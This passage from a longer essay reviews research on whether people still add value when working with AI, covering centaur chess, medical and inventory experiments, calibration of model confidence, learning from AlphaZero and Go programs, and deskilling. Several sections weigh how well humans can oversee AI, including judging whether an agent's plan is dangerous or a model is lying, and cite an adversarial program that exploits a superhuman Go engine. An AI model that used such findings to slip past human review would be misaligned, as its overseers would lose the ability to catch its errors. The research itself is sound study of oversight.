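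If a fifth of such pairs produced a winner, a match of 500 pairs would have 100 winners. If the human partners added nothing, centaurs would win 60 or more of those 100 pairs only about 3 per cent of the time, so 60 wins would be fairly good evidence that the humans helped. But 500 pairs means 1,000 games, more than seven championship finals combined, and nobody seems to have played such a match at correspondence speed.

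The ICCF has tried openings of this kind in an event for highly rated players, according to *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum discussion started by Uski. These openings may bring back wins, but both sides are still centaurs, so a win could come from a better computer as easily as from a better human.

A proper test would also need a third competitor, an engine managed by a program that chooses which lines to examine more deeply. If centaurs beat the plain engine but not the managed one, that would support Kasparov's lesson that a good process matters, but not that a person has to run it.

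A human working with an engine probably played better than the engine alone for at least a decade after Deep Blue, and perhaps for two decades in correspondence chess. Since then, any improvement from the human has been too small to show in results.

### How far ahead the engines are

The gap between an engine and an unaided person is easier to estimate. Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which rise when they score better than expected and fall when they score worse. If a player's rating is D points below an opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

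E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With equal ratings, D is 0 and the expected score is one half. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, has been rated about 2,840 in recent years, and engine testers rate the strongest engines at about 3,640. The difference is 800, so Carlsen's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10²), or 1/101. In 101 games he could expect one point, which might mean two draws and 99 losses.

This figure is rough because the two ratings come from separate groups. Nastasio points out that engines earn theirs by playing other engines. Ratings measure differences within a group, and nothing ties the engines' scale to the human one. If the true gap were 600 points, Carlsen would score about 3 per cent, and if it were 1,000, about 0.3 per cent. Careless comparisons between groups can give absurd results. One contributor to the Lichess discussion compares Stockfish's 3,700 with the grandmaster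 Hikaru Nakamura's 3,500 on chess.com and concludes that they are almost level. The formula would then give Nakamura 24 per cent, which no human could score against a modern engine.

### What chess can show about control

A person with an engine can play as well as the engine by copying its moves, so the matching claim holds for chess in that limited sense. But copying a move doesn't require understanding it, and whether people can learn what engines have found is a separate question. The record also shows that a partnership can stop being better than the engine alone while the person still makes every final decision.

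Chess provides very little evidence about the control claim. Like Samuel's checkers program, Stockfish can win every game and still do only what its user sets it to do. Correspondence players also have plenty of time, because the ICCF gives them 50 days for every ten moves and nothing changes on the board until somebody enters a move. People who use AI agents to run software or trade shares have no rule that makes the other side wait.

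## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Researchers have run many experiments to test whether people improve on an AI's answers, though nobody seems to have played the match that would show whether people still improve on a chess engine's moves. They give the same questions to people, to an AI and to people who can see the AI's answers, then compare the scores. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a person reviewing its answers corrects seven of the ten errors but wrongly changes nine correct answers. Together they score 90 + 7 − 9 = 88, two fewer than the AI alone.

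She is not a careless reviewer, since she changed 70 per cent of the wrong answers and only 10 per cent of the right ones. But there were nine times as many right answers to spoil. If the AI's accuracy is a, and she corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its correct answers, the team beats the AI only if

c × (1 − a) > w × a

When an AI is 90 per cent accurate, someone who corrects 70 per cent of its errors can spoil just under 8 per cent of its correct answers before the two together do worse than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 99 per cent, that limit falls to about 0.7 per cent. She then has to be far more selective about which answers she changes, even if she is as good as ever at spotting errors.

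Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this condition. They assume that when the person and the AI independently reach the same answer, the team gives that answer. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the team beats both if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when she keeps her own answer over the AI's. If the person is more accurate, the same condition applies to the cases in which she adopts the AI's answer instead of her own.

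### Why overlapping information matters

Whether a person can meet this condition depends partly on what she knows that the AI doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that one person in a thousand has. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, the doctor flags 70 who are ill and 999 who are healthy, so a patient she flags has only a 6.5 per cent chance of being ill. If the AI's mistakes are independent of hers, they both flag the same 49 ill people and about ten of the same healthy ones. A patient flagged by both has an 83 per cent chance of being ill, which may justify treatment when one flag did not.

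But the AI may be reading the same X-ray as the doctor, and a harmless shadow may mislead them both. If they flag exactly the same people, a patient with two flags still has a 6.5 per cent chance of being ill. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as an independent second opinion will think the chance is 83 per cent. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

In Amin and colleagues' model, a person and an AI each estimate a quantity from equally reliable clues, some of which they share. The person knows how accurate the AI is in general but treats its estimate as independent of her own, so she counts the shared clues twice.

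The table below applies their formulas to a doctor who has six clues and whose knowledge of typical patients is as informative as six more. She already has two-thirds of the AI's clues. The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better. A doctor who knew only about typical patients would have an error of 1.

| AI's clues | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, double-counting | Doctor with AI, combining perfectly |
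|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

When the AI has three clues, it makes the double-counting doctor slightly worse, because the one new clue helps her less than the double-counting hurts her. When it has six, the two together do better than either alone. When it has nine, the AI alone does better than the two together. At this degree of overlap, the two complement each other only when the AI has between about four and six and a half clues.

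If the doctor has fewer than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps her, and the partnership remains the best choice for longer. If she has more than three-quarters of them, the partnership is never the best choice in this example, and the hospital should switch from the doctor alone to the AI alone as soon as the AI becomes more accurate than she is.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform people working with it if AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it. That condition matters because a doctor who perfectly combined their own information with the AI's would never do worse than the AI. The researchers describe an idealized person and leave it to later research to measure how much the two sets of information overlap in real work. They treat the overlap as roughly constant as AI improves, but accept that new sensors could change it. A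 camera in the consulting room, for example, might give the AI clues that only the doctor used to have.

### The evidence up to 2024, and some later medical trials

The best-known summary of the older experiments is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, so the AI extended its users' abilities. But together they did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

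The combination tended to beat both people and the AI when people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better, so the average combines opposite results. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

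These results are now largely of historical interest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the experiments predate today's leading language models and that many used simple classifiers. The results also differed widely, and chance explains only about 2 per cent of that variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

A randomized trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, tested whether GPT-4, a language model, helped doctors with diagnosis. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half with their usual reference sources and half with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors who had GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than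 the doctors who worked without it. The comparison favoured GPT-4 in one respect, because somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts.

Goh and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a second trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, which tested 92 doctors on decisions about how to manage a patient's care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone, whereas in the first trial they had scored lower than the AI. They spent about two minutes longer on each case than doctors without it.

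Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven other medical studies, in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. These were not randomized trials, and five of the seven used a simulated AI. The combination beat both the clinicians and the AI in three studies. In one, endoscopists assessing growths in the bowel were right 77 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 80 per cent. The clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI in all three of these studies, while the AI was more accurate in the other four. Seven studies are not many, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same pattern.

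### Choosing between a person's answer and a language model's

Two experiments from 2026 tested language models on harder and more varied questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with more than 420 people recruited online. Its 1,886 questions covered subjects from graduate-level science to detecting deception. On the 952 questions in the final comparison, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time, while the answer most people chose was right 49.9 per cent of the time.

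Xu and colleagues then had software choose between the people's answer and the AI's. It chose the people's answer when the AI's confidence was low and the people's was higher, using cut-offs tuned on separate questions. The best version scored 69.3 per cent, getting about four more answers right than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had only a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting a gain this small, so the result is almost no evidence that the gain was real.

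The participants could add little, because they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Even if they had picked the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it, the score would have risen only to about 78 per cent. Experts might add more, since these participants were members of the public, who are unlikely to be able to correct a model on graduate physics.

This is also an odd use of a tool, because the software determined when a person's answer counted. It used the AI's answer on 93 to 99 per cent of the questions.

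In October, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of judgements closer to those that people supervising AI have to make, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, and chose tasks that models often get wrong. Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right 65.3 per cent of the time, and groups of three people, voting, were right 62.5 per cent. The model and the groups made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever either of them gave it would have scored 78.0 per cent.

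The possible gain of almost 13 points is large, but part of it is probably out of reach, because some of the people's correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and no method can tell in advance which guesses will be lucky. Even a tossed coin would appear to offer a large gain on yes-or-no questions. It would be right about half the time when the AI was wrong, so someone who always knew when to trust it could raise the score from 65 per cent to more than 80.

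The same caution applies to their finding that pairing a person with an AI offers a larger possible gain than pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini. This suggests that a person is a less redundant check than a second AI, but guessing also makes people's errors less like an AI's.

The methods that Shi and colleagues tested achieved almost none of the possible gain. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with AI. For each one, they picked the best rule for choosing between answers after seeing the test results, which gave the methods an advantage. Even so, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the person and the AI. Some combinations helped, but no method helped consistently.

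### An experiment in which people improved on the AI

People did better in an experiment on ordering stock. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants play a game of ordering three products over many periods, with demand taken from real data. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs. Each participant played once under each of three arrangements, and the researchers also ran the same games without participants. The scores are profits on a common scale.

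| Who placed the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| A standard stock-control formula | 0.376 |
| A person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| A language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| A person advised by that language model | 0.534 |
| That language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People advised by the model scored about 10 per cent higher than the model alone. Baek and colleagues registered the experiment in advance, and a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

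They could also see where the improvement came from. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on the way. The model sometimes failed to detect this and ordered too little, whereas the players noticed the missing stock and ordered more. In a game about a blazer, players ordered less than the model recommended during the summer and more as autumn approached.

An average can rise like this even if no one playing with the AI does better than the better of the two would alone, because weak players might copy the AI and strong players ignore it. Each person played a given game only once, so Baek and colleagues could not rule this out by comparing each person's scores with and without the AI. Instead, they compared the two groups' distributions of scores. Suppose 80 per cent of people would score below 0.5 if each could only match the better of their own play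 and the AI's, but only 20 per cent of people playing with the AI score below 0.5. Then at least 60 per cent must have done better than both. By this reasoning, at least 30 to 60 per cent of the players, depending on the game, did better with the AI than either they or it would have done alone.

This is good evidence that people and AI complement each other, though it comes from three products and one classroom. The people "without AI" also had the formula's advice, so nobody tested unaided judgement. Part of the human advantage may not last, because a programmer could probably set the system to write off orders that are long overdue.

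The last row of the table matters most for people who use agents. When players could give only general guidance every four periods, they did no better than the model alone. Players improved on the model only when they decided every order. Baek and colleagues think more frequent or better-organized guidance might narrow the gap, but an agent's user normally sets a goal and checks in occasionally, which is closer to the arrangement that didn't help.

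### Why people fail to catch the AI's errors

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. The reviewer who turned 90 correct answers into 88 over-relied on the AI three times and under-relied on it nine times. People usually worry more about over-reliance, but either can make a team perform worse than the AI alone.

Under-reliance on the AI caused most of the lost accuracy in the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. In 284 cases, radiologists reading knee scans were wrong and the AI was right, and they kept their wrong answer in 238 of them, or 84 per cent. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer in only 21 of 223 cases. In all four of the studies where clinicians working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, they kept a wrong answer more often than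 they accepted the AI's correction.

Campagner and colleagues blame these four failures on a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI because it is so strong. But by their own counts, the clinicians overrode the AI too readily, which suggests almost the opposite. The clinicians may have done this partly because they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues of forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Small adjustments to a computer's forecast tended to make it less accurate, while large ones tended to improve it. A manager who makes a large change probably knows something specific, such as that a customer has cancelled, whereas one who makes a small change may just feel that the number looks a little high.

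Over-reliance is more of a problem when people see the AI's answer before forming their own. Xu and colleagues showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where the model was especially unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's own 37.7. The participants had mostly become better at agreeing with the AI when it was right. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly but by only 5 on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

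Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing up to three possible answers in random order and hiding how confident the AI was in each. But groups of three still did worse with help on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, answering 20.6 per cent correctly, compared with 36.7 per cent without help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the groups did better on the questions Sonnet got right. The share of all questions on which people could have corrected Sonnet fell from about 13 per cent to about 7. In one set of tasks, they also recognized fewer of the dangerous plans with help, 81 per cent compared with 90. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the difference.

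An AI can also direct people's attention to the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each task into smaller questions and pass people the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy on long reading passages by 25 points but didn't help with detecting deception. For example, if an AI might have been deceiving someone about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced questions about gardening, so people were never asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

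#### Confidence that does not mark the mistakes

A reviewer could avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance on an AI if she knew which of its answers to doubt. The AI's confidence can be accurate on average without helping her identify them. If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence in every answer, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot use it to tell which fifth of the answers are wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that she also needs the AI's confidence to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. They call this property *metacognitive sensitivity*.

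Suppose the reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time when she works alone. With the AI just described, her best strategy is to always follow it, which scores 80 out of 100. Another AI gets only 75 out of 100 right, but it marks 60 of its answers as confident and 40 as unsure. It gets 57 of the confident answers right and 18 of the unsure ones. If she follows it on the 60 and answers the other 40 herself, she gets 57 + 28 = 85 right, since 28 is 70 per cent of 40, so she does better with the less accurate AI.

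Li and Steyvers derived the conditions under which this happens and tested the idea on 110 people, who judged which colour was most common among moving dots. People did better with an AI that was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer finds the 40 questions the AI is unsure about no harder than the rest, but questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Participants in the study by Xu and colleagues got half of all the questions right, but only 28 per cent of those the AI was especially unsure about.

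Language models' stated confidence is also a weak guide to their errors. By Shi and colleagues' figures, Sonnet's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. The figure for Gemini is 68 per cent, and chance would give 50. On the tasks about deception, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to report confidence between 80 and 100 per cent whether they are right or wrong.

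A system that sends a person only the AI's low-confidence answers will therefore miss errors that the AI makes with high confidence. Sending the person every answer would solve that problem but bring back the checking that the system was meant to reduce.

### What short tasks with known answers cannot show about control

Control depends on noticing a problem, judging it and acting in time, but these experiments mostly test the judging. The researchers choose what to show participants and ask a question about it, so participants don't have to notice that something needs attention. In most of the experiments, nothing moves on until the participant answers, and a wrong answer harms no one. The stock-ordering game is more realistic because a bad order affects later periods, but it still doesn't move on until the player decides.

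The AIs in these experiments also make errors much more often than a system anyone would want to use. Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the questions that Shi and colleagues asked, so their participants had good reason to stay alert. Someone overseeing an agent that makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 steps has less reason to. An hour's experiment can't show whether people will still be able to check an AI after years of relying on it.

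Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that researchers can establish complementarity only after they have the right answers. A supervisor deciding whether to stop an agent doesn't have those answers. Past results can still give her some evidence that a way of working is reliable, but she needs to know whether the task or the AI has changed since then.

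Ferrario and colleagues also object that complementarity is only relative. A team that gets 30 per cent of its answers right achieves complementarity if neither member could get more than 25 per cent alone. The measure also doesn't count the time the person spends, and Shi and colleagues found that people who spent much longer on a question were not consistently more accurate.

A team's average score doesn't show how serious its errors are, either. Suppose each of the reviewer's nine wrong overrides causes a delay that costs £100, while one of her seven corrections stops an agent from deleting records worth £1 million. She has lowered the team's score from 90 to 88 but saved the company nearly £1 million. Conversely, a manager who knows when blazers sell may improve on an AI's orders all year but be unable to cancel a disastrous one that it has already sent to the supplier.

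## Whether people learn what the machines have found, and what they forget

Over months or years, a person who uses a device may get better by studying what it does, or get worse because she no longer practises. An experiment that lasts an hour cannot measure these changes. *Absorption* means learning to understand and use, without the device, what the device has found. People who absorb a lot can better judge the device's work. People who lose skills can fall behind even a device that has stopped improving.

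### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The best evidence that people can learn what machines have found comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game without copying human games, so it may use ideas no person has thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for such ideas and taught some of them to four grandmasters.

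To choose a move, AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers. One of the lists that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers. They represented a concept as a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. If the concept were an attack on the king, positions with a strong attack should score highly.

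Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search to find weights for concepts that nobody had named. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations of a game and chooses one. They assumed that the choice usually has a reason, such as bringing more pieces into play, so they looked for weights that scored positions along the chosen line higher than those along the rejected lines. When the point of a plan was to avoid something, they reversed the comparison. They favoured solutions in which most of the weights were zero, to keep irrelevant information out of the concept. They also searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, preferred different moves, because those differences came from what the program had learned late in its training.

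This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that fitted only one position. To find out which ones they could teach, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing a given concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then tested the rest for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct each concept better from AlphaZero's games than from games between people. Of these, 27.1 per cent failed, which left fewer than two in every hundred of the original candidates.

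The four grandmasters included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles before attempting new ones on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

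| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error is the usual measure of how much such an average varies by chance. This one looks too small, because eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3 by the ordinary formula. Even so, a gain this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance.

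The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. The players may have learned to look for strange moves rather than learning these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains much, since top players already look for unobvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have helped to settle the matter. The researchers made that comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but there are few top grandmasters to recruit.

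One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on an unusual concept. In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero, playing White, moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to move it immediately. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

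Schut and colleagues can describe this concept only roughly, and they admit that it isn't clear what its examples have in common. The player may therefore have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet put into words. This is real learning, and chess players have always relied on judgement they can't fully explain, but such an idea would be hard to pass on to a colleague or write into a safety rule.

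Some ideas didn't transfer. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the article, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one position but, after studying the concept, rejected its move in another because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero gave less weight to the pawn and more to space. In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. The researchers also point out that a person can learn an idea from AlphaZero but can't acquire its computing power, which lets it defend complicated positions that people would rather avoid.

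The result shows that people can learn some things from a machine that plays far better than they do. It doesn't show what share of the machine's knowledge they could learn, because Schut and colleagues taught only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, and their students were some of the best players in the world. Each player also had to learn separately, whereas the owner of a program that has learned something can copy it almost for free.

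### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have absorbed ideas from machines on a much larger scale. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, and other superhuman programs followed over the next year or so. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the best move KataGo could find.

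The quality of the professionals' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not previously played in their records. That move tends to come later in the game each year because the records keep growing, but after the superhuman programs arrived, it suddenly began to come earlier. New moves also became much less risky. They had scored 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than familiar moves in comparable circumstances, but the difference fell to 0.09 after the programs arrived.

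All professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no group without AI to compare them with. Judging moves with KataGo might also give higher scores to players who copy the style of such programs, including any systematic mistakes. But after decades of little improvement, players improved so suddenly that the programs probably contributed.

Players might have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

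- About 40 per cent of all the moves matched KataGo's first choice. When the researchers looked only at the other 60 per cent, the quality still rose.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left every recorded sequence, so a player could hardly have memorised the best reply. Quality nevertheless improved between moves 21 and 50.
- When an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred sequence, a player who had only memorised that sequence should have been lost. The replies to such departures improved too.

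Memorisation probably helped in the opening, but it can't explain all of this. An earlier study by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), also suggests that players did more than copy. The study analysed 1.3 million professional moves and found that players learned after they could see the reasoning behind an AI's moves, not when they could see only the moves.

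Professionals are still much weaker than the programs. An improved version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against top players around New Year 2017. When Lee retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. So people can learn a lot from a device and still be much too weak to judge its best work.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. It plays ordinary Go badly but wins by exploiting a flaw in KataGo, which can fail to detect when a large ring of its own stones is in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. For someone who has to supervise a device, learning its weakness may be more useful than learning to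 play a little more like it.

### Students who practised with ChatGPT

Lee and Kramnik had spent decades mastering their games before these programs existed, but other people use AI while they are still learning. The best-known trial of AI use by learners took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which *PNAS* published in 2025, reports on nearly a thousand mathematics students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they came from about fifty classrooms in three year groups, and the trial took up four 90-minute sessions.

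Some students practised without AI, some with a standard version of ChatGPT built on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints but not the answer. All of them then took a test without AI. The table uses figures from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* and sets the results of students who practised without AI at 100.

| | Practice problems solved | Test score |
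|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Standard ChatGPT | 148 | 83 |
| Version that gave hints | 227 | about 100 |

If students who had practised alone scored 60 marks, those who had practised with standard ChatGPT would score about 50. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the program as a "crutch" during practice.

Giving hints prevented almost all of the harm, but students with the hints learned no more than those without AI, although they solved more than twice as many practice problems. Success with a device is therefore a poor guide to what its user can do alone, even when the device is designed to teach. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

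This study covered only one school and one subject, and language models have improved a lot since 2023. It isn't obvious which way that would change the result. A better model would mislead students less often, but it would also give them less reason to work things out for themselves.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among working programmers. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, they recruited 52 people, mostly junior software engineers. They asked the participants to complete tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. None of the participants knew Trio, and half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio.

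The people with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, according to a summary by Engineer's Codex. If scores followed a bell curve, the average participant with AI did worse than about 77 per cent of those without it. The group with AI took a median of 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, but the difference was small enough to be chance. On average, they learned less without clearly working faster.

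The largest difference was in debugging, which means finding and correcting faults in code, and those who had used the assistant did worse at it. This matters more than forgetting the name of a command, which a programmer can look up, because someone who delegates code to an AI needs to be able to tell when the code is wrong.

How much people learned varied with how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, and in three of them participants kept thinking about the problem and learned well. Some of these participants asked for explanations as well as code, for example. Those who handed over the whole task worked a little faster but learned little. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the people who asked questions may have been keener to learn in the first place. The school trial is stronger evidence that design matters, because students didn't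 choose which version they received.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke questions whether the experiment proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as many readers assumed. It doesn't prove anything that general. The participants spent less than half an hour on Trio, a library they might never use again, and took the quiz immediately afterward. On a real project, they might have learned Trio gradually by fixing what went wrong, or sensibly decided that it wasn't worth learning. The experiment does show that a person can produce working code with AI and be unable to explain it minutes later, which leaves them poorly prepared to supervise more of it.

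### Doctors who were already experts

When students or new users of a library fail to learn a skill, The Next Web calls it "never-skilling", to distinguish it from *deskilling*, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse. The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Doctors can remove growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

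*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, they used the AI on some days and switched it off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

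The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent before they had AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Their rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, which was also lower than before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. Anyone who compared only the later rates, with and without AI, would have concluded that AI was helping.

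The fall has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the introduction of AI to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, although there were few of them.

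Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which could explain the fall even if they kept their skills.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after doctors stop using AI altogether. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

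| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group, so the doctors had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill. They suggest that the Polish effect may appear only while doctors are still using AI on other days, and may wear off once they stop. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. Some of the less experienced ones also did very few examinations in the last stage.

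A critical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, identified direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues, however, describe another colonoscopy study, a three-year Japanese one by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and doctors who were already good at it continued to improve. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but it compared only six people.

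The evidence that experts lose skill is much weaker than the evidence that beginners fail to gain it, because the school trial and the programming experiment assigned people to groups at random and the colonoscopy studies could not.

### Losing long division and losing the ability to check

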